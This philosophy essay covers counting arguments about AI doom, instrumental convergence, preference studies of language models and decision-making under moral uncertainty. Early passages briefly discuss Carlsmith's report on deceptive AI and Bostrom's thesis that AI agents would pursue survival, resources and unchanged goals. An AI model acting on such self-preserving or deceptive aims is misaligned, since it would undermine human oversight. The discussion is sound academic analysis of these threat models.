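Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. They consider a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which researchers trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Nearly all the assignments that fit the 992 examples get most other sums wrong, so anyone relying on a counting argument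 would expect the network to have only memorised its examples. But networks trained on this problem do learn to add pairs of numbers that weren't in their examples.

Networks can learn the bad rules. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new cases and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on others. Ordinary training could have produced such a network, but it almost never does. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments with the creationist claim that evolution couldn't have produced working proteins because almost all possible proteins are useless. Evolution doesn't pick proteins at random, so the fraction that are useful doesn't show how likely evolution is to find one.

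Several people defended counting in reply. One commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope argued that a proper count gives more weight to simpler rules. A simple rule takes up less of the program, which leaves more ways to fill in the rest, so more programs follow it. This kind of count can predict that networks will learn to add. But the result then depends mostly on the weighting, and someone has to show what the weighting implies about goals.

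Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive AI was the main target of the criticism, gave the example of a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out there on Saturday, it is sensible to guess that he ate Chinese food. We needn't give up that guess if we later learn that he chose to play golf even though there were many more cinemas he could have gone to.

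Carlsmith is right that counting can be reasonable when we know almost nothing else. But the restaurant count is also informative because restaurants tend to open where people want to eat, whereas the number of possible value systems doesn't depend on how many people would adopt them. A critic of the 2026 post argued that values friendly to human beings would be rare under nearly any probability measure that wasn't designed to favour them. The post's author replied that this was itself a counting argument, applied to probability measures instead of values.

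The addition example doesn't show that people would agree about values either. The network's examples all come from one simple pattern, and we can check its answers on new sums. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, argues that values have no such check. If a mind has false beliefs about its surroundings, its predictions fail, but nothing similar happens to a mind whose values merely differ from ours. A realist may think we have other ways to detect mistakes about value, such as intuition. But if Yudkowsky is right, we can't infer from the success of science that moral reflection would lead everyone to the same values.

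### Random desires and shared means

Minds that disagree about what matters might still act alike. The H and S villagers, for example, all want sound boats and good weather forecasts. Bostrom's second thesis is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, including survival, resources and keeping their goals unchanged. If he is right, agreement in behaviour is weak evidence of agreement in basic values.

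In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this by choosing a probability measure over possible desires and working out the consequences. He imagines an agent, Sia, and describes her desires with a number for each possible world. Under this measure, we expect every world to satisfy her equally well, and each is as likely to exceed that level by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. How much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others.

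Under these conditions, for any two options with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But with three or more options, one can be more likely than the others to be her favourite. Suppose the numbers for all worlds follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an option's expected value is σ√(Σ P(W)²), where P(W) is the probability that the option leads to world W. An option with a certain result has a standard deviation of σ, while one that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability has a standard deviation of σ/2. The certain option is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, so it is more likely to come first and also to come last.

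In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three options have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. He also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but none towards survival or resources as such. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that a superintelligent machine would probably be disastrous for humanity. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rational agents need to preserve their goals in order to achieve them.

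Gallow's third condition is hard to accept because someone who loves a world with a million happy fish will probably also like a world with a million and one. If we expect minds to value similar worlds similarly, some of his results may change. In a discussion of the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow invites critics to say which probabilities they would use instead. That request is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that most possible minds would disagree with us.

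### The preferences of language models

Researchers can now compare the preferences of AI systems with different abilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 18 open-source and 5 proprietary *language models* (AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear to have no preference.

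The researchers then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and assumed that the model would choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

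These numbers fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers about three outcomes would be circular a quarter of the time, but the largest models' answers were circular less than 1% of the time. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

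More capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of models by *cosine similarity*, which treats each model's list of utilities as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. We would expect this growing similarity if better-informed minds tended to agree.

But Mazeika and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the models learnt from much of the same text. Students who have all read the same textbook may agree more as they learn it better, whether or not the textbook is right. To test whether reflection makes values converge, researchers would need systems with very different training and starting values. The study also compares models of different sizes rather than following any one model as it reflects.

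Some of the shared preferences also look like mistakes. The researchers calculate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, though its answer to a direct question might contradict this. The models' political preferences were also closely clustered. The researchers then retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that the change carried over to new questions. If the model remained as capable as before, this is slight evidence for the orthogonality thesis.

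It is also uncertain how much the answers reveal about values. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't refuse or call the question absurd. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences language models express can change a great deal with how the question is presented. Even perfect consistency would show only that a model had a ranking, and Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger has one too.

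### How close agreement would have to be

Even minds that agree about nearly everything may want very different futures. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing pain. They tend to think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty. The villagers who followed rules A and B before the fish farm were in a similar position.

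In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future could be free of obvious evils and still miss most of the good it could have had, because of a single mistake about, for example, which beings matter. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the same 2025 series, asks whether people would correct such mistakes by reflecting. Reflection would be enough only if most people reached the same view, that view was right, and they cared enough to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that all three conditions would be met. Smith's account makes the last condition easy to meet, because it holds that fully rational people already want to do what they have reason to do. For a realist like Parfit, that condition must be met separately, since everyone in a village could agree that fishing was wrong and still go fishing.

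## Choosing while unsure of both facts and values

The villagers have to decide about the fish farm before they agree about values. Under rule A, which counts only pain, the farm scores −10. Under rule B, which also counts pleasure, it scores +20. Under both rules, stopping fishing scores 0 and carrying on scores −10. Suppose Ann has to vote, and she gives rule A a 0.6 probability of being right and rule B 0.4.

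Ann could follow the more likely rule and reject the farm. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that she should also consider how much is at stake. They define an option's *choiceworthiness* as the strength of the reasons to choose it, according to a given moral theory. Its *expected choiceworthiness* is its average score across theories, weighted by their probabilities. For the farm, this is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = +2, compared with 0 for stopping. Ann should therefore vote for the farm, even though she thinks it is probably wrong, because its possible gain under B is large enough to outweigh the more likely loss under A.

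Doubt about facts fits into the same sum. If P(f, v) is the probability that the facts are f and the correct value system is v, an option's expected choiceworthiness is

Σ P(f, v) × (the option's score under v if the facts are f).

This is an average over Gibbard's pairs. If fish feel nothing, the farm scores 0 under both rules. If Ann also thinks there is an even chance of that, the farm's expected score falls from +2 to +1.

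### Why not follow the likeliest theory

If people act on the moral theory they find most likely, their decisions can depend on how the theories are divided. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She is 60% confident in utilitarianism, under which she ought to kill, and 40% confident in a theory under which killing is wrong. She then learns that there are two slightly different kinds of utilitarianism, and gives each 30%. The theory against killing is now the one she finds most likely, so her decision changes, although she is still 60% confident that she ought to kill. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this, because splitting a theory in two doesn't change the sum.

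She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, however the theories are divided up. But this ignores how wrong the other options might be. Another character, Susan, has three ways of using a medicine and can't decide whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of the options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems best, even though Susan is certain it is wrong.

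It makes sense to give moral claims probabilities between 0 and 1 even if moral truths are necessary. Mathematical truths are necessary too, but if you haven't worked out the thousandth digit of π, ten cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

### Whether the scales match

Doubling every score that rule A gives doesn't change its ranking of the options or its advice about gambles, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warmer. But the farm's expected score becomes 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 20 = −4, so Ann should vote against it. Her vote changes once we multiply A's scores by more than 4/3, and rule A alone doesn't determine which scale to use.

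Although some philosophers conclude that we can never compare scores across theories, MacAskill and colleagues think we often can if the theories have something in common. For example, a utilitarian who counts only human welfare and one who counts the welfare of all animals seem to agree about how good it is to save a human life, which gives them a common unit. A and B both subtract one point for each unit of pain, so the original scores are the natural ones to use, and by those scores the farm is the better choice.

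Two theories can share a part in more than one way. Suppose Harry is deciding whether to eat chicken, and is unsure whether a human's welfare matters 10,000 times as much as an animal's or just as much. If they matter equally, either animals matter far more than he thought or humans matter far less. On the scores that MacAskill and colleagues give, Harry should avoid chicken if he gives equality a probability above about 0.9% in the case where animals matter more, or about 98.9% in the case where humans matter less. They treat the two cases as different moral theories, each of which may deserve some credence. If Ann splits her 0.6 evenly between A and a version of A with doubled scores, the farm scores −1.

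When theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues want to give each one *equal say*, so that its influence depends only on its probability. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed rescaling each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are over all the options. They use the *Borda rule* for theories that only rank the options and give no distances between them. This rule gives an option a point for each alternative it beats and takes one away for each that beats it.

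The table applies these methods to the village's three options, always with the same two rules and the same probabilities.

| Method | Farm's score minus stopping's | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | +2 | **farm** |
| Rule A's scores doubled | −4 | stopping |
| Equal range | −0.33 | stopping |
| Equal variance | −0.63 | stopping |
| Borda rule | −1 | stopping |

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result of the methods based on equal say. Suppose the villagers could build a much crueller farm, with 100 units of pain and no pleasure. Both rules score it at −100, far below everything else. But adding it changes the range and variance of A's scores more than B's, so the original farm now narrowly beats stopping under both methods.

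MacAskill and colleagues can avoid this by measuring the spread over all possible options, not just the available ones. But they then need a way to weigh those options against each other, which raises the same difficulty as finding a probability measure over value systems. Equal say also gives the wrong result when more really is at stake according to one theory. If we equalise the range of the two kinds of utilitarianism, human lives become less valuable merely because animals have become more valuable. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use equal say only when no real comparison between the theories exists.

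### What it is worth to find out

Suppose Ann could learn which rule is correct before she votes. If it is A, which has a probability of 0.6, she will choose stopping and score 0. If it is B, which has a probability of 0.4, she will build the farm and score 20. Her expected score is therefore 8. If she votes now, her expected score is 2, so learning the answer is worth 8 − 2 = 6.

If we double A's scores, the best she can do without learning the answer is 0, so learning it is worth 8. Doubling the scale reverses her vote, but she has good reason to find out more on either scale.

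Ann is unlikely to become certain which rule is correct. Suppose she can ask an adviser who identifies the correct rule with probability r, whichever rule it is. If he is right more than about 57% of the time, his advice is worth 14r − 8, which is 4.6 when he is right 90% of the time. If he is right less often than about 57%, his advice is worth nothing, because she would build the farm whatever he said.

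MacAskill and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which the leader of a foundation has $10 million to spend. For every $100, she can either gain a year of healthy human life by preventing malaria or improve the lives of 3,800 hens by campaigning for cage-free eggs. She is 99% sure that better conditions for hens have no value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. With these figures, preventing malaria is the better choice. But learning for certain which view is right would be worth $3.7 million to her. If the majority view among philosophers is right 90% of the time, learning it is worth about $2.3 million. That value falls to about $300,000 if the majority is right 75% of the time, and to zero if it is right 70% of the time.

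These figures depend on invented probabilities, but the authors are right that people rarely pay for this kind of research. They estimate that probably less than 0.05% of the world's income goes to asking what we ought to do. They count arguments, experiences and intuitions as *moral information* if they should change someone's beliefs about basic moral questions. The calculation assumes that some of Ann's changes of mind would be improvements. A realist can explain this easily, but an expressivist has to explain what makes one plan better informed than another if no fact about value is left to learn.

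### Keeping options open

Suppose the villagers can never get rid of the farm once they build it. If they vote now, building it has an expected score of 2. If they wait until they know the right rule, their expected score is 8. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay lowers their score by less than 6. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will find the right rule, waiting raises their expected score by at most 0.6.

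The case for waiting depends on the farm being permanent, since there is less reason to put off a decision that people can reverse. If the villagers could close the farm without lasting damage, they could build it now and close it if A turned out to be right. They would risk causing some pain for nothing, but they would have the benefit of the farm if B was right.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. MacAskill and colleagues mention a government considering a carbon tax that doesn't know how to weigh people alive now against future generations. More carbon enters the air each year it spends thinking about this. Similarly, if the villagers go on fishing while they think about the farm, they are choosing an option that scores −10 under both rules, so they would do better to stop fishing in the meantime.

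Someone else may also take the decision away from them, for example by buying the only suitable bay. People who profit from fishing can always ask for one more study. And the villagers who vote in ten years may not be wiser. If reflection leads careful people to different values, those villagers may use the option in a way that Ann would hate. Keeping options open is valuable only if the people who later choose are likely to know more and to act on what they know.

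### Theories with extreme stakes

Ann has considered only two rules, but there are vastly more. Suppose she gives a probability of one in a thousand to a third rule that scores the farm at −10,000. This rule takes 10 points off the farm's expected score. That outweighs the 2 points from A and B, so her vote now depends on a rule she thinks is almost certainly false.

MacAskill and colleagues use the term *fanaticism* for the problem that a moral theory with infinite stakes can determine a choice even when it is very unlikely to be true. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. The expected score of lying is minus infinity, and it would be the same if his confidence in the second theory were any smaller amount above zero.

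Doug could give such theories a probability of zero, but then no evidence could change his mind about them. He could instead accept the result and refuse to lie, but he should also give some probability to the view that it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options then have infinite scores for and against them, and the calculation gives no answer.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that factual uncertainty causes the same problem, since someone might think there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. The problem is therefore no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently, but this doesn't help Doug. The usual remedy is to limit how good or bad anything can be. They think this has serious problems too, because our decisions would depend strangely on past events and the advice would become bizarre near the limits.

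They also suggest that the theory about lying might only rank Doug's options, in which case he could use the Borda rule. Or perhaps lying is equally bad on both theories, and saving lives is almost worthless by comparison on the strict one. If Doug gives this second comparison even a small probability, he should lie. But MacAskill and colleagues admit that it is the less natural one, so Doug's decision would still depend on a view he thinks is unlikely.

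The problem also arises with finite scores. The rule that scores the farm at −10,000 has a counterpart that scores it at +10,000. If they are equally probable, they cancel out. But if the first rule is more probable by just over two chances in ten thousand, Ann should vote against the farm. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that accurately. There is also always another rule with twice the stakes, so the total may have no definite value unless probabilities fall quickly enough as the stakes rise.

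### Theories nobody has thought of

Ann might also suspect that nobody has thought of the correct theory yet, and history gives her some reason to. MacAskill and colleagues argue that every past generation has committed terrible wrongs because of false moral views, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to get even the broad picture right.

An unknown theory is hard to include in the calculation because it has no scores. Suppose Ann gives a total probability of 0.2 to theories she has never considered and shrinks the probabilities of A and B in proportion. A and B now contribute 1.6 to the farm's score. If the unknown theories score the farm below −8 on average, she should vote against it. Rule A already scores it at −10, so a theory would not have to be very strange to score it below −8.

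She could ignore the unknown theories, which amounts to assuming that they wouldn't change her choice. She could also assume that they are as likely to favour the farm as to oppose it, but past moral mistakes followed a pattern. Slave owners and opponents of women's rights gave too little weight to the people they harmed, so an undiscovered mistake may also concern someone the villagers overlook. That is a reason to be careful with fish, but not a conclusive one, because the farm becomes more attractive if the villagers have overlooked the pleasure that fish feel.

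Keeping options open is a better response, because it doesn't require Ann to guess the content of the unknown theory. But it doesn't help if every option closes off something important. New theories could also keep appearing for ever, so at some point the villagers have to decide with the theories they have.

### How to spread probability

Ann needs a reason for the probabilities she assigns even to theories she knows about. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which probability distributions are reasonable. The principle of indifference doesn't solve the problem, because it gives different answers for different lists of theories.

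Suppose she adds rule C, under which a unit of pleasure matters a tenth as much as a unit of pain. The farm scores 3 − 10 = −7 under C. If A, B and C are equally likely, its expected score is (−10 + 20 − 7)/3 = +1. But she could first ask whether pleasure matters at all, give each answer a probability of 0.5, and split the probability for "yes" equally between B and C. A then has a probability of 0.5, B and C have 0.25 each, and the farm's expected score is −5 + 5 − 1.75 = −1.75. She would build the farm in the first case but not in the second.

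Ann can check whether her verdict stays the same when she spreads the probabilities differently. She would still reject carrying on with fishing, since all three rules score it below stopping, but her verdict on the farm would change under some spreads. This check is useful, but it can't settle close decisions, and hardly any verdict will pass it if she includes enough strange theories.

### Harman's objection

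Some philosophers think Ann shouldn't be doing these calculations. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that what a person ought to do usually depends on her beliefs about ordinary facts and on which moral theory is true, but not on her moral beliefs. On this view, if rule A is correct and Ann knows how the farm would affect the fish, she ought to vote against the farm, however confident she is in rule B.

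Harman knows that "ought" can depend on what a person believes. A woman who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is the cure does what she should, in one sense, even if it turns out to be poison, and nobody should blame her. But Harman thinks moral mistakes are different, because someone who is certain of a false moral view is often to blame for acting on it. If people ought to act on how probable they find each moral view, then that person ought to do whatever his view requires and isn't to blame when he does.

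In one of Harman's examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has been listening to speakers who claim that teaching a woman to drive is deeply wrong. They haven't changed his beliefs about how well women drive, but he now gives their moral view a 10% probability. If teaching her would be more than nine times as wrong on that view as breaking his promise is on his usual view, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by refusing to teach her. Harman thinks the daughter would be right to resent his refusal, even if she knew he was only avoiding a moral risk.

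Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that we should use the probabilities a person's evidence supports rather than the ones he has. A few speeches against women drivers are poor evidence, so Bob shouldn't have given the speakers' view a 10% probability. This is a good answer about Bob, but it works less well for someone who grew up hearing only such speeches from people he had every reason to trust, because his evidence might support the false view.

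The best response to such cases separates blame from advice. MacAskill and colleagues ask what a conscientious person with certain beliefs would choose, and they leave open when people deserve blame. A man might choose sensibly given his moral beliefs and still deserve blame for what those beliefs led him to do. Harman rejects this because she thinks people are to blame only if they did something they shouldn't have done given their state of mind. But her alternative is that Ann should do whatever the true theory requires, which doesn't help Ann decide how to vote.

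### Weatherson on moral risk

*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) compares two women. Carla is baking a cake and finds a bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha wants a steak and is almost certain, after much study, that eating meat is permissible. Both have a safe alternative. Weatherson thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak if her view is correct.

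He first attacks the principle that it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when a definitely permissible option is available. Suppose Martha accepts this principle and thinks that eating vegetables is certainly permissible and eating meat almost certainly is. She can then deduce that eating meat is wrong, which contradicts what she thought. So anyone who accepts the principle can't coherently be nearly sure that eating meat is permissible, though this is an ordinary state of mind.

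This doesn't refute MacAskill and colleagues, who call the risky option *inappropriate*, not wrong. An option can be inappropriate because it might be wrong, even if it isn't. Weatherson thinks such changes of wording lose the intuition that made the principle attractive, and he finds it odd to call Martha irrational but not immoral.

Weatherson also objects to the motive. A good person avoids harming others because she cares about them, not because she wants to avoid wrongdoing as such, a motive Michael Smith called *moral fetishism*. Carla cares about the people who might eat her cake. Martha already knows what happens to the cow, so Weatherson thinks that if she gives up steak only to avoid the risk of being wrong, she is concerned only with her own moral record.

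This seems true of some people but not of Ann. She may care about the fish and be unsure what that requires, just as a father may worry about whether to be strict because he loves his child.

Factual and moral doubt are also hard to separate sharply. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. On Weatherson's view, whether the risk should stop her from eating chicken could depend on which kind of doubt she has, so she might have to find that out before deciding. It seems more sensible to treat both kinds of doubt the same way, at least when deciding what to do. Weatherson is right, though, that nobody should give in to every argument that begins "but you might be wrong". MacAskill and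 colleagues agree, because whether to give in depends on how likely the rival view is and what one would have to give up to follow it.

### Parity and commitment

So far Ann has had something left to find out. Ruth Chang thinks a choice can be hard even when a person knows all the facts and all her reasons, and so has nothing left to find out. "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

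Suppose the correct value system counts both freedom from pain and a pleasant life, and Ann judges that neither the farm nor stopping is better. If the two were exactly equal, one extra unit of pleasure would make the farm better. But a farm with 31 units may still not seem better than stopping. Chang calls such a case a hard choice rather than a tie.

Chang argues against the view that the options can't be compared. We could make the farm slightly worse again and again, until it was clearly worse than stopping, and it is hard to believe that one of these small changes made two incomparable options comparable. But this resembles the argument that losing one hair never makes a man bald. John Broome thinks the apparent fourth relation may just be vagueness about which option is better.

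We can imitate parity with numbers by giving the value system a range of weights. Suppose a unit of pleasure can count for anything between a quarter and a half of a unit of pain. The farm then scores somewhere between −2.5 and +5. With one more unit of pleasure it scores between −2.25 and +5.5, so it still isn't clearly better than stopping. It would need more than 40 units of pleasure in total to be better on every weight. MacAskill and colleagues propose a similar method for theories that can't compare some options. Their method counts one option as better only if it has the higher expected score on every permitted way of filling in the gaps. Chang would say that a range of exact scores misdescribes parity, since there was never an exact score.

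In "Commitments, Reasons, and the Will" (2013), Chang explains how a person can choose between such options without tossing a coin. The person can *commit* to one option and so gain a new reason to choose it. If Ann commits herself to a bay without a farm, that becomes part of what she stands for. Her neighbour can commit himself to the farm, and neither need be mistaken.

Critics find it suspicious that someone could create a reason just by willing it. Caligula could then commit himself to cruelty and claim to have a reason for it. Chang blocks this by holding that commitment can create reasons only when existing reasons don't settle the choice. If Parfit is right about reasons, the suffering of Caligula's victims settles the choice against cruelty. Ann therefore still has to ask which value system is correct, because she needs at least part of the answer to know which options are on a par.

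Commitment does help with the money pump. If Ann regards the fishing licence and the market stall as on a par, committing herself to the stall gives her a reason not to swap it back for the licence and end up a coin poorer.

If the farm and stopping are on a par, no study of ethics will show Ann which is better, so there is no point in delaying the vote to find out. But being stuck for that reason may feel just like being stuck because she has missed an argument. If she commits too early, she may stop looking for an answer she could have found.
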